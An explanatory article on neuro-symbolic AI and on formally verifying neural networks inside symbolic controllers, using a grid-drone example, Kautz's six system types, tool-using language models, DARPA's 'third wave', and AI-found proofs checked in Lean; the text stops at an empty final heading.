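# Neuro-symbolic systems and the verification of neural networks inside symbolic controllers

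## Background: controllers, neural networks and proofs of safety

A neuro-symbolic system combines trained neural networks with explicit symbolic structure, such as written rules or a program. Some of these systems control robots and drones, where a bad decision can break things or hurt people, so engineers would like a proof of safety before deploying them. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that provides such proofs. It uses mathematical argument, usually aided by software, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the argument covers.

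Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, describe a small example. A drone crosses a grid, one square at a time, toward a target square, and some of the other squares hold obstacles. A neural network picks the direction. Its input is four numbers, the column and row of the drone and the column and row of the target, and its output is one of five answers: up, down, left, right or stay put. A few written rules decide when to ask it. If the drone has reached the target, the rules call for a new target. They do the same if the network last answered "stay put", which they treat as a sign that the drone cannot get there. In all other cases they call the network, and the drone moves as it directs. (The rules form a behavior tree, a branching checklist that the drone's computer runs from the top at every step.)

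The network's four inputs do not include the obstacles' positions. The researchers trained the network with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, on a single grid, so any information about the obstacles is stored in its parameters. If the obstacles moved, the network would still steer according to the old layout.

### What the network computes

A neural network consists of many small units, its neurons, and each neuron does a short piece of arithmetic:

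y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the neuron's inputs, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is the activation function. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a neuron has weight −1 on the drone's column, weight 1 on the target's column, weight 0 on both rows, and a bias of 0. With the drone in column 3 and the target in column 7, the sum is −3 + 7 = 4, and the neuron gives 4. If the target is in column 1 instead, the sum is −2, so the neuron gives 0. This neuron measures how far the target lies to the right of the drone. Trained neurons are seldom this simple, because a training program rather than a person sets their weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's answers match the examples.

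In a feedforward network, neurons are arranged in layers, and numbers pass only forward, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output layer. The drone's output layer has five neurons, one per answer, and the network returns the answer whose neuron has the largest value. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats such a network as a graph without loops that computes a fixed function from one list of real numbers to another. Each call runs the same steps and keeps nothing from earlier calls, so the drone's network always returns the same direction for the same four numbers.

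The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) trained networks for a ten-by-ten grid. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and roughly ten thousand weights and biases.

### Controller, plant and closed loop

Control engineers distinguish between the controller and the plant. The controller chooses actions, and here it consists of the rules and the network together. The plant is the physical or simulated process that the controller acts on, which here is the drone's body moving over the grid. The state is all the information needed at a given moment to work out what can happen next. For the drone, it consists of the drone's position, the target's position, and the rules' memory, which holds only the last action and whether a new target has just been requested.

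Controller and plant take turns. Write s for the state, a for the action, C for the controller and P for the plant:

aₜ = C(sₜ), and then sₜ₊₁ ∈ P(sₜ, aₜ)

On the grid, P is almost trivial. "Right" adds one to the drone's column number, unless the drone is already at the edge. The symbol ∈ ("is one of") allows for more than one possible next state, since a new target may appear on any square. A proof has to cover all of them, however unlikely.

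A controller and its plant form a closed loop because the controller's output at each step affects its input at the next. The drone's controller, for example, chooses each move based on the position that its earlier moves produced. A lawn sprinkler on a timer, by contrast, runs in open loop, since it waters the grass whether or not it has rained.

The word "symbolic" describes the rules, not the network, and it means four things: the rules work with discrete values, such as "up" or "target reached"; the values have names; explicit rules define what follows from what; and a person can read all the rules and predict what they will do. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in *On the reliability of programs* that "the only reason for manipulating symbols is that they stand for something else". The symbol "target reached" stands for a fact about the drone and a square. None of the network's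 ten thousand weights was designed to stand for anything in that way.

Readable rules can still be wrong. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt another group's drone controller, which contained no neural network, and found that a low-battery warning could mask a later critical one, so that the drone failed to land.

### Testing and proof

An engineer could test the simulated drone by flying it from a thousand random squares and counting the crashes. This would cover only a sample of the allowed cases, whereas verification makes a claim about all of them.

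Dijkstra used the example of a multiplier to argue for proof over testing. His university's computer multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ per second, trying each one once would have taken some 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. He proposed reasoning from the machine's internal structure, instead of treating it as a black box, to show that if certain cases work, all the others must.

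Testing can, however, prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs and every one is tried, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. The ten-by-ten grid allows 100 drone positions and 100 target positions, so a computer can run the network on all 10,000 inputs. If the drone instead reported its position and the target's as four 32-bit numbers, there would be 2¹²⁸ inputs, and testing them all would take far longer than Dijkstra's 30,000 years.

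Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal verification considers every possible execution and can prove that failures are absent, but it scales badly to large systems. They note that black-box testing can handle large systems but only samples their possible executions.

A proof also requires an exact statement to prove, which is hard to give for neural networks. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat, which is why people train networks to do it. Albarghouthi therefore gives up on full correctness and proves particular properties that any acceptable network should have. Each property has a precondition, which says which inputs count, and a postcondition, which says what must then be true of the output. For example, if there is an obstacle to the right of a robot, the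 network that chooses where it moves should not answer "right". A full specification has one such property for each of the four directions. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think that writing a specification is harder than verifying it. The robot example hints at why, since a network that always answers "stay put" satisfies all four properties without ever moving the robot.

A counterexample is an allowed case that breaks the property. Suppose the drone is in column 3 with an obstacle beside it in column 4, the target is in column 9, and the network outputs "right". This input disproves the property, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

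A verifier is a program that looks for proofs and counterexamples. It is sound if it never reports that an unsafe system is safe. If a sound verifier reports that the network never sends the drone into an obstacle on its right, then no combination of drone and target squares makes the network do so. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a slightly stricter definition, which also requires every reported counterexample to be genuine. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question. For any drone network, a complete verifier eventually produces either a proof of safety or a pair of squares for which the network steers the drone into the obstacle.

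Soundness alone is cheap. A verifier that answers "don't know" to everything is perfectly sound. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete usually lose information somewhere in exchange for speed. Suppose one of them works out that the drone must be in column 3 or column 5, and stores this as "columns 3 to 5". If column 4 holds an obstacle, the verifier can no longer rule out a crash that could never happen, and it has to give up. (Bound propagation, a fast method that pushes ranges of values through a network's layers, makes this kind of sacrifice.)

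The scoring at the field's annual competition shows how much its members care about soundness. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for running out of time. It lost 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as it earned for fifteen correct ones. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce the counterexample. The time limits matter too, because completeness guarantees only an eventual answer, which may come much later than anyone is willing to wait.

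### Properties that unfold over time

The property about the obstacle on the right concerns one call to the network, whereas a flight is a sequence of states. Requirements on flights come in two basic kinds. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard account, which models a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is defined as the set of acceptable sequences.

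A safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point in an execution, and nothing afterwards can repair it, just as a drone that has hit a wall cannot undo the collision by flying on. The simplest safety properties are invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state, meaning every state the system can reach from an allowed starting state. For example, "the drone is never in an obstacle" is an invariant.

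A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the drone reaches its target. No finite stretch of flight can violate such a property, because a drone that has hovered for an hour might still set off in the next minute. Watching a drone for any length of time can therefore reveal a broken invariant, but observation alone can never show that a liveness property has failed. Showing that takes an argument about the future, for instance that the drone has returned to exactly the same state as before and can repeat the same loop forever.

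The proofs differ as well. To prove an invariant, one shows that it holds at the start and that no step can break it. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of moves left on the drone's route. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the drone arrives unharmed" combines never hitting anything with eventually getting there.

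Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The drone's requirements need only two operators from one version of it, Computation Tree Logic. Both operators refer to paths, which are possible courses of events from now on.

- AG p, read "always p", means that p holds in every state on every path. The drone's invariant is AG (the drone is not in an obstacle).
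- AF p, read "eventually p on every path", means that whichever way events unfold, a state where p holds will come. The drone's liveness property is AF (the drone is at the target).

AF is a strong requirement because it must hold on every path. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that has no neural network and may move in any of four directions at each step. AF (the drone is at the target) is false for this drone because on one possible path it moves up and down forever. A weaker property is true, namely that from every state some path leads to the target. If the drone chose its directions at random, it would almost certainly arrive eventually, but AF would still be false, since one path that never reaches the target is enough to make it false. AF also sets no deadline, so a drone that arrives after a million moves satisfies it. Requiring arrival within fifty moves means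 adding a step counter to the state and writing the limit into the property.

These operators can be combined. Because the drone keeps getting new targets, Serbinowska and colleagues (2025) require that, at every point, either the target lies inside an obstacle or the drone eventually reaches it on every path. In symbols, this is AG (the target is in an obstacle, or AF (the drone is at the target)).

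With these definitions, we can ask two precise questions about the drone. The first is whether the network's output on a single call is acceptable for every combination of drone square and target square it might receive. The second is whether the drone always arrives unharmed over a whole flight, from every allowed start and through every choice of new targets, which depends on the rules, the network and the plant together.

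## What makes a system neuro-symbolic

A system is usually called neuro-symbolic when a neural network and symbolic rules each handle part of its task. In the drone's controller, the network chooses directions, while the rules detect when the drone has arrived and request a new target, so it needs both.

Nobody has turned that working meaning into a definition the whole field accepts. De Smet and De Raedt's *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) criticizes the "alphabet soup" of systems and proposes a formal definition that combines logic with beliefs, which are weights attached to statements, such as probabilities. The definition suits several of the systems described below, but it is an awkward fit for the drone, whose rules take the network's answer as given. In July 2025, 34 specialists spent a week on the subject at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference center. Their report, *(Actual) Neurosymbolic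 AI* (Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), leaves open some basic questions, including whether the learning part must be a neural network, whether the reasoning part must use logic in the strict sense, and what counts as a symbol.

### Names and vectors

Symbolic programs and neural networks represent knowledge differently. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) call a representation localist if each concept has its own identifier, and distributed if each concept is a vector (a list of continuous numbers).

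Suppose an obstacle stands in column 4, row 6 of the drone's grid. A program can record this in the line blocked(4, 6). Anyone can find the line, and deleting it removes only that fact. The drone's network contains no such line. When the drone is in column 3 of that row, the values of the 1,000 hidden neurons together push the score for "right" below the score for some other answer. No single value means "blocked", and the weights involved also help to steer the drone elsewhere on the grid. If someone removes the obstacle, the network needs more training, which may change its behavior on other squares.

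Networks can also have localist parts. For example, each of the drone's five output neurons stands for one named answer, and the rules take the network's result from these neurons.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb think that distributed representations are better for learning, and that localist ones are better for reasoning and for going beyond the training examples. They illustrate this with the function f(x) = x. A network trained on numbers up to 100 may come close to it in that range and be far off at a million, whereas the written rule "return the input" is exact for every number.

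### Kautz's six types

Henry Kautz sorted neuro-symbolic systems into six types in a 2020 lecture, published as *The Third AI Summer* (2022). The types differ mainly in which part, neural or symbolic, contains the other or feeds into it. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb discuss the same six types but define the last three differently.

In Type 1, symbols go into a network and symbols come out. For example, a translation program turns English words into vectors, does all its computation on the vectors, and turns the result into French words. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb remark that some people may question including this type, since it is just standard deep learning. It does not qualify under the working meaning above, because the computation uses no explicit structure.

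Type 2 is a symbolic program that calls a network as a subroutine. Kautz writes it as Symbolic[Neuro], and his example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a Go grandmaster. The tree of possible moves in Go contains about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, so no computer can search it all. AlphaGo's search program builds only part of the tree and passes each new position to two networks, which the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the policy network and the value network. The policy network assigns a probability to each move, and the value network estimates who will win. The search then concentrates on the promising moves. Because the legal moves come from written rules, a bad estimate can make AlphaGo play badly but cannot cause an illegal move.

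In Type 3, a network turns raw input into symbols and passes them to a reasoning program. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network recognizes the objects, and a symbolic program works out how they relate. Jiayuan Mao, who led the work, told a reporter for *Nature* that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. She said that with the symbolic part added, a tenth as many examples are enough for the same accuracy, and a hundredth as many for 92%.

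DeepProbLog, another Type 3 system, passes on probabilities as well as symbols. It extends ProbLog, a programming language in which logical facts carry probabilities, by letting networks supply some of those probabilities. Suppose it has to add two handwritten digits. The network reads the first image as a 3 with probability 0.9 and as an 8 with probability 0.1. It reads the second as a 5 with probability 0.8 and as a 6 with probability 0.2. Addition is a written rule, so the program only has to multiply the probabilities for each pair of readings:

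P(sum = 8) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

P(sum = 9) = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

The remaining 0.10 is split between 13 and 14. Training the network requires only the correct sum. If the sum is 9, the rule implies that the digits were probably 3 and 6, and the training program adjusts the network toward those readings. Luc De Raedt, one of DeepProbLog's creators, describes the general method as starting from a logic, adding probabilities, and letting networks decide some of the basic statements. His abstract is collected in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024).

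Type 4 systems put symbolic knowledge into the network before it runs, which for Kautz means through training data. His example is a network that solves problems in symbolic mathematics, such as integrals. A conventional program differentiates x² to get 2x, and the pair becomes a training example with 2x as the question and x² as the answer. Differentiating is much easier than integrating, so the program can produce many correct examples. The drone's network similarly learned from routes that the A* algorithm had found. One system can therefore belong to two types. The drone system is Type 4 because of how its network was trained, and Type 2 because its rules call the network.

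d'Avila Garcez and Lamb extend Type 4 to networks whose initial weights encode rules. Take a neuron with two inputs, both with weight 1, and a bias of −1. It computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron gives 1 when both inputs are true and 0 otherwise, so it computes the logical "and". In Logical Neural Networks, every element of a formula has its own neuron in this way, which makes the representation localist. Unless the designers restrict the weights, however, further training can shift them until the neuron no longer computes "and".

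Type 5, as d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe it, uses logic to influence training through the loss, the number that measures how wrong a network's answers are and that training tries to reduce. One of their examples is Logic Tensor Networks, which give each statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Consider the rule "if the square on the right is blocked, do not go right". Let a be the truth value of the "if" part and b that of the "then" part. One common formula for the truth value of the whole rule is

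min(1, 1 − a + b)

Suppose the square is blocked, so a = 1, and the network gives "right" a value of 0.3. Then "not right" has the value b = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the rule has the value min(1, 1 − 1 + 0.7) = 0.7. This is 0.3 short of full truth, and the training program adds that shortfall to the loss. Further training tends to lower the value of "right" on this square.

Putting a rule in the loss doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold, though. The rule about blocked squares has to hold everywhere, and a simple way to score "everywhere" is to take an average. If the rule is completely true on 99 squares and completely false on one, the average is 0.99, but the drone still flies into the obstacle beside that one square. Hitzler and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car that has to decide when to stop. A safety rule in the loss makes violations less likely, but only a final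 reasoning layer that enforces the rule while the car is driving can rule them out.

Kautz's article distinguishes Types 4 and 5 differently. In it, Type 4 concerns training data, and Type 5 covers rules that serve as templates for the network's structure.

Kautz's Type 6, written Neuro[Symbolic], reverses AlphaGo's arrangement: the neural network is the main system and contains a symbolic reasoning engine. For d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, a full Type 6 system would do the reasoning in the network itself, including combinatorial reasoning such as finding a workable timetable among millions of candidates. They knew of no such system in 2020, but they mention attempts to make a network do unification, a basic step in theorem proving that finds substitutions to make two expressions match. A symbolic program matches father(X, Ann) with father(Bob, Y) by setting X to Bob and Y to Ann. A network that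 compares vectors instead can also match "father" with "dad" to some degree, which a symbolic program would reject.

### Inside the network or beside it

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb offer a simpler choice between two designs. In an integrated design, engineers translate the symbols into a network, and the reasoning happens there. In a hybrid design, the network and a symbolic system remain separate and communicate through an explicit interface. The two researchers have spent decades on integration, but they suspect that hybrids may be the better choice in practice, because reasoning is discrete and exact while learning is continuous and approximate. Unification is a case in point: a conventional program does it efficiently, but it is notoriously hard to build into a network.

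Kautz's types do not match the distinction between hybrid and integrated systems neatly. AlphaGo and DeepProbLog are hybrids, and Logical Neural Networks are integrated. Logic Tensor Networks are harder to classify, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb themselves call them tightly coupled in one passage and a hybrid system in another. Both descriptions are fair, because the logic shapes the network's weights during training, but a user can still write a new formula afterwards and check how far the trained network satisfies it.

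Engineers can also translate in the other direction, from a trained network to readable rules. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, defines the field by a cycle of putting rules into a network, training it, extracting new rules, and reasoning about them. The extracted rules usually match the network only approximately, and researchers call the degree of agreement fidelity. Verifying the rules is therefore not usually enough to verify the network. Even if the two agree in 99% of cases, they may disagree about the square next to the obstacle.

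### Cases at the edge

A spam filter made of a single neural network takes words as input and outputs the label "spam" or "not spam". The words and labels are symbols, so Kautz would call it Type 1, but d'Avila Garcez argues that symbolic inputs and outputs are not enough to make a system neuro-symbolic. Software written in an ordinary programming language is not enough either, since practically every network has that. d'Avila Garcez's view fits the working definition better, because the network does all the sorting.

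Suppose a network proposes a speed v for a robot, and one handwritten line replaces it with min(v, 2), so the motors never receive a command above 2 meters per second. The line helps determine the robot's speed, so the controller barely qualifies as neuro-symbolic. Many researchers would object that the line does no reasoning. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), for example, describes the field as supporting neural networks with reasoning mechanisms, and taking the smaller of two numbers hardly counts as reasoning.

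Still, this trivial rule gives a guarantee that the training methods above cannot. The commanded speed never exceeds 2, whatever the network outputs, and this can be proved without examining the network's weights. The guarantee covers only the command. The robot's actual speed may be higher on a steep slope, and the robot can still drive slowly into a wall.

### Language models that call tools

A language model that calls a calculator or a proof checker is the most disputed case. Kautz describes such a system in his essay *Tools Are All You Need*, in Nerode and Liu's collection. In 2024 he gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a puzzle about three houses in a row, their owners and their pets. Alice owns the house with the cat, the house with the dog is not next to it, and Charles lives somewhere to the right of Alice. GPT-4 reasoned step by step in plain English and wrongly put the dog next door to the cat.

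Kautz then gave GPT-4 access to a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or reports that none exist. GPT-4 translated the puzzle into a formula, a short program passed the formula to the solver, and the solver found the right arrangement: Alice and the cat, then Charles and the bird, then Bob and the dog.

The solver can only work with the formula it receives. For a puzzle about four ambassadors, GPT-4 left out the requirement that no two of them share a property, such as the color of a tie. In another test, GPT-4 had to show that a conclusion follows from certain facts. The right method is to add the negation of the conclusion to the facts and check whether the solver finds a contradiction. GPT-4 added the conclusion itself, which could show only that the conclusion was possible. The solver worked properly in both cases, and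 Kautz corrected GPT-4's mistakes with extra instructions.

Kautz concludes from his experiment that a language model with reasoning tools is enough for true intelligence. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have also disagreed about the more modest question of whether such a combination is neuro-symbolic.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for neuro-symbolic AI for decades, applies the term broadly. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he counted Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, as neuro-symbolic because of the conventional code around its language model, which includes an if-then conditional with 486 branch points. He and Vaishak Belle are slightly more careful in their joint paper. They count language models that use code interpreters, but add in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter qualifies in the same way as a satisfiability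 solver.

d'Avila Garcez separates the model from the system around it. He does not consider a language model neuro-symbolic by itself, but he accepts agentic AI, in which a model's output includes code that a computer then runs, once symbolic manipulation is part of it. He also sees a danger there, because running code without a formal account of its meaning can have consequences that nobody foresaw.

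One chapter of the Dagstuhl report raises but does not answer the question of whether language models are inherently neuro-symbolic. Another recommends using them to translate problems for symbolic solvers as a promising neuro-symbolic approach. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) includes Logic-LM, a system of this kind. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes tool use as an area where neuro-symbolic principles have re-emerged, because part of the task goes to components with an explicit meaning. It also warns that models' choice of tools can be unstable and that one reasoning error can lead to others.

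*Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) takes the broadest view. It treats language models trained to follow instructions as symbolic systems in their own right, with the instructions as their symbols. This definition of "symbolic" is too broad to be useful for verification. Unlike with the drone's rules, nobody can predict exactly what a language model will do with an English instruction.

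Much of the disagreement is about how much "symbolic" should include. If it includes any conventional code, almost every product that contains a network is neuro-symbolic, including the camera app on a phone. Restricting it to formal logic may exclude the drone's checklist. Under the working definition, a language model with a calculator is neuro-symbolic because the calculator does the arithmetic, while the same model without tools is not.

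A proof of safety depends more on who wrote the symbolic part, and when. People wrote the drone's rules before the flight, so a verifier can examine them. When a language model writes a Python program and immediately runs it, there is no program to examine in advance, so a proof would have to cover every program the model might write. A correct proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts only valid proofs, so it never accepts a false theorem, whatever the model submits. The model may still prove a different theorem from the one the user wanted.

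### Where a proof can be divided

The drone's network and rules interact only when the network returns one of five named answers. This allows a verifier to split the proof that the drone never enters an obstacle into two parts. The first part concerns only the network and shows that it never answers with the direction of an obstacle next to the drone. The second part assumes this, treats the network as a black box, and shows that the rules and the grid keep the drone out of every obstacle, provided that the drone did not start in one.

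Any controller that calls a network as a subroutine has such a boundary. This arrangement is common in robotics. Belle and Marcus note that a logic-based control layer there can work largely independently of the neural layers below it. AlphaGo has the same kind of boundary between its search program and its two networks.

When a network feeds a reasoning program, the boundary between them is also clear, but the network's half of the proof can be hard even to state. For the Concept Learner, this half would have to show that the network identifies a rubber ball whenever the picture contains one. That requires a mathematical definition of all pictures of rubber balls, which nobody has, just as nobody has one for pictures of cats.

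If the rules went into the training data or the loss, the running system has no boundary between neural and symbolic parts. Verification then covers a single network, and the rules are useful only as properties to check. Reasoning that takes place entirely inside a network also has no such boundary. A language model that calls a solver does have one, but the model's output determines when the solver is called and what it receives, so the solver's guarantees cover only the formulas it is given.

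A symbolic controller that runs neural networks is therefore a loosely coupled system, like AlphaGo. The drone's network was also trained using the A* algorithm, but this does not affect the proof, because the verifier checks only the trained weights.

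## The claim that neuro-symbolic AI is a third wave

The phrase "third wave of AI" has two meanings. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, uses it for machines with certain abilities, above all the ability to adapt to new situations, and does not specify how to build them. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb use it for a way of building machines that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

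### DARPA's three waves

In 2017, John Launchbury, then head of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described the waves in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He rated each on its ability to perceive, learn, abstract (apply knowledge gained at one level to another) and reason.

Launchbury called the first wave "handcrafted knowledge", in which experts write down what they know as rules and a computer works out what follows. One of his examples is TurboTax, which reasons well about a tax return but learns nothing and can perceive little beyond the form. Such systems did badly outdoors. In 2004 DARPA held a desert race for self-driving cars, and no car got further than eight miles, because the vision systems could not tell a distant rock from a shadow. Five cars finished the race a year later, and Launchbury credits machine learning for the improvement.

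The second wave, "statistical learning", includes machine learning methods such as neural networks. Launchbury rated it high on perceiving and learning and low on reasoning and abstracting. He called its systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". For instance, one network correctly classified a picture of a panda, but after an engineer added a carefully designed distortion that people could not see, it labeled the animal a gibbon with 99% confidence.

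The third wave, "contextual adaptation", was still to come. Its systems would build models that explain what they perceive. Such a system could explain that a picture shows a cat because it has ears, paws and fur, where a second-wave system could report only that "cat" had the highest probability. It would also learn from one or two examples instead of 50,000. Launchbury mentions a program that recognizes handwritten digits using a model of how the hand moves to form each one.

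This definition does not require a system to combine neural and symbolic parts. Launchbury came close to requiring it when he wrote that the first two waves were insufficient by themselves and needed to be brought together, but he defined the third wave by what its systems can do. *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from Prabhakar's time as DARPA's director, lists third-wave technologies such as explainable AI, continuous learning and causal models, none of which requires a particular design. The slides also place AlphaGo in the second wave, although Kautz counts it as neuro-symbolic.

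DARPA did not reserve the money for neuro-symbolic research either. DARPA (2018) announced a campaign called AI Next, with more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programs. In Senate testimony the following year, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, said the campaign's aims included making second-wave technology more robust and putting it to use. He thought the real breakthrough would depend on common sense, and DARPA was funding two approaches to it. One group of researchers would build models that learn about objects, places and other agents from experience, as infants do. Another would compile a repository of common-sense knowledge, partly by hand and partly by having programs read the Web.

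### The argument for a combination

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb put "The 3rd Wave" in the subtitle of their 2020 paper, which a journal published in 2023. In his restatement of December 2025, d'Avila Garcez dates the first wave to the expert systems of the 1980s, which he calls well-founded but inefficient, and the second to the deep networks of the 2010s, which he calls efficient but unsound. (DARPA's dates are the 1960s and the 1990s.) The third wave is supposed to be both efficient and sound.

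A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. A single large network that adapted to new situations and explained its answers would belong to DARPA's third wave but would not be neuro-symbolic. The drone's controller is neuro-symbolic, but it does not adapt to context, since it would keep steering by the old layout if someone moved the obstacles.

The case for the combination rests on four claims:

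1. Neural networks by themselves reason and extrapolate unreliably.
2. Symbolic systems reason exactly.
3. A combined system can keep the networks' ability to learn and the symbols' exactness.
4. People can check such a system well enough to rely on it.

### How reliably networks reason

d'Avila Garcez's main reason for distrusting networks is that their errors accumulate. A language model produces text one piece at a time and takes each piece as input for the next, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose that each step of an argument is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that nothing corrects mistakes. The probability that all n steps are right is then

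pⁿ

With p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right about 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. A symbolic program that applies the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C" loses no accuracy as the chain grows. d'Avila Garcez also points to a 2024 study in which changing only the names in a problem could greatly affect how well language models solved it. He concludes that relying on ever larger networks "has failed".

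Less than a year later, AI systems were proving major open theorems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, with an average of about three hours of computing per result. One paper proves that the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

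No training example contained these proofs, so it is hard to maintain the strong version of the first claim, that networks cannot reason beyond their examples. The weaker version concerns how often they go wrong. OpenAI's model tried some 4,000 problems, but failing to solve an open problem is not an error, so the corrections to the published papers are more informative. Leech and colleagues found that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. That is a good record, though OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the discarded attempts may have been worse.

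Networks have also begun to help people find mistakes in each other's work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft, written by a mathematician without AI, that aimed to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. The draft appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof, and within about eight hours several readers had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

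Both sides of the dispute can claim the new theorems, because many of them come with proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing out every step of a mathematical proof. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic. These rules are handcrafted knowledge in Launchbury's sense. The theorems are a success for neuro-symbolic AI if the networks needed Lean to find the proofs, but mostly a success for networks if Lean only confirmed finished work.

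The public evidence doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI's results. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, so the model could evidently express many of its arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. It may still have used Lean during search or training. Marcus, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or whether the process was iterative. He thought the system could be a step toward general intelligence or just "a clever leveraging of Lean" in a field where a computer can check the answers.

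Alpöge's proof depends on Lean much more clearly. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. If the code had been written without a checker, with independent errors at a rate of one line per million, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would have been about 1 in 24 million. The code almost certainly went through Lean many times while it was being written, and without Lean nobody could have confirmed the result within a day. The search also depended on a human expert. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided it from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

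The first claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Large networks can reason well, but they still make mistakes without warning, and a very long argument needs an exact check. Even this may overrate the networks used in controllers. The drone's small network cannot reread its own answers, so the achievements of OpenAI's largest model are very weak evidence of what the drone's network can do.

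### What symbolic systems are exact about

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, how an exact system can be exact about the wrong thing. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean which states that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement, but they might miss a mistake that made the theorem too easy to prove.

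A Lean proof can also be correct but omit the paper's main theorem. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state that theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never described the code as covering more.

The checker may also be faulty. In 2026, Lean's kernel had a soundness bug that could in principle have let it accept a false proof. Mathematicians guarded against both dangers when they checked the Riemann proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, an expert-vetted library of mathematics. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the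 proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

Symbolic reasoning can be as exact as its supporters say, as long as the symbols are right. In number theory, experts can check the definitions. The cars in the desert race had a harder problem, because a logically sound rule about rocks doesn't help a car that mistakes a rock for a shadow.

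### Combination or scale

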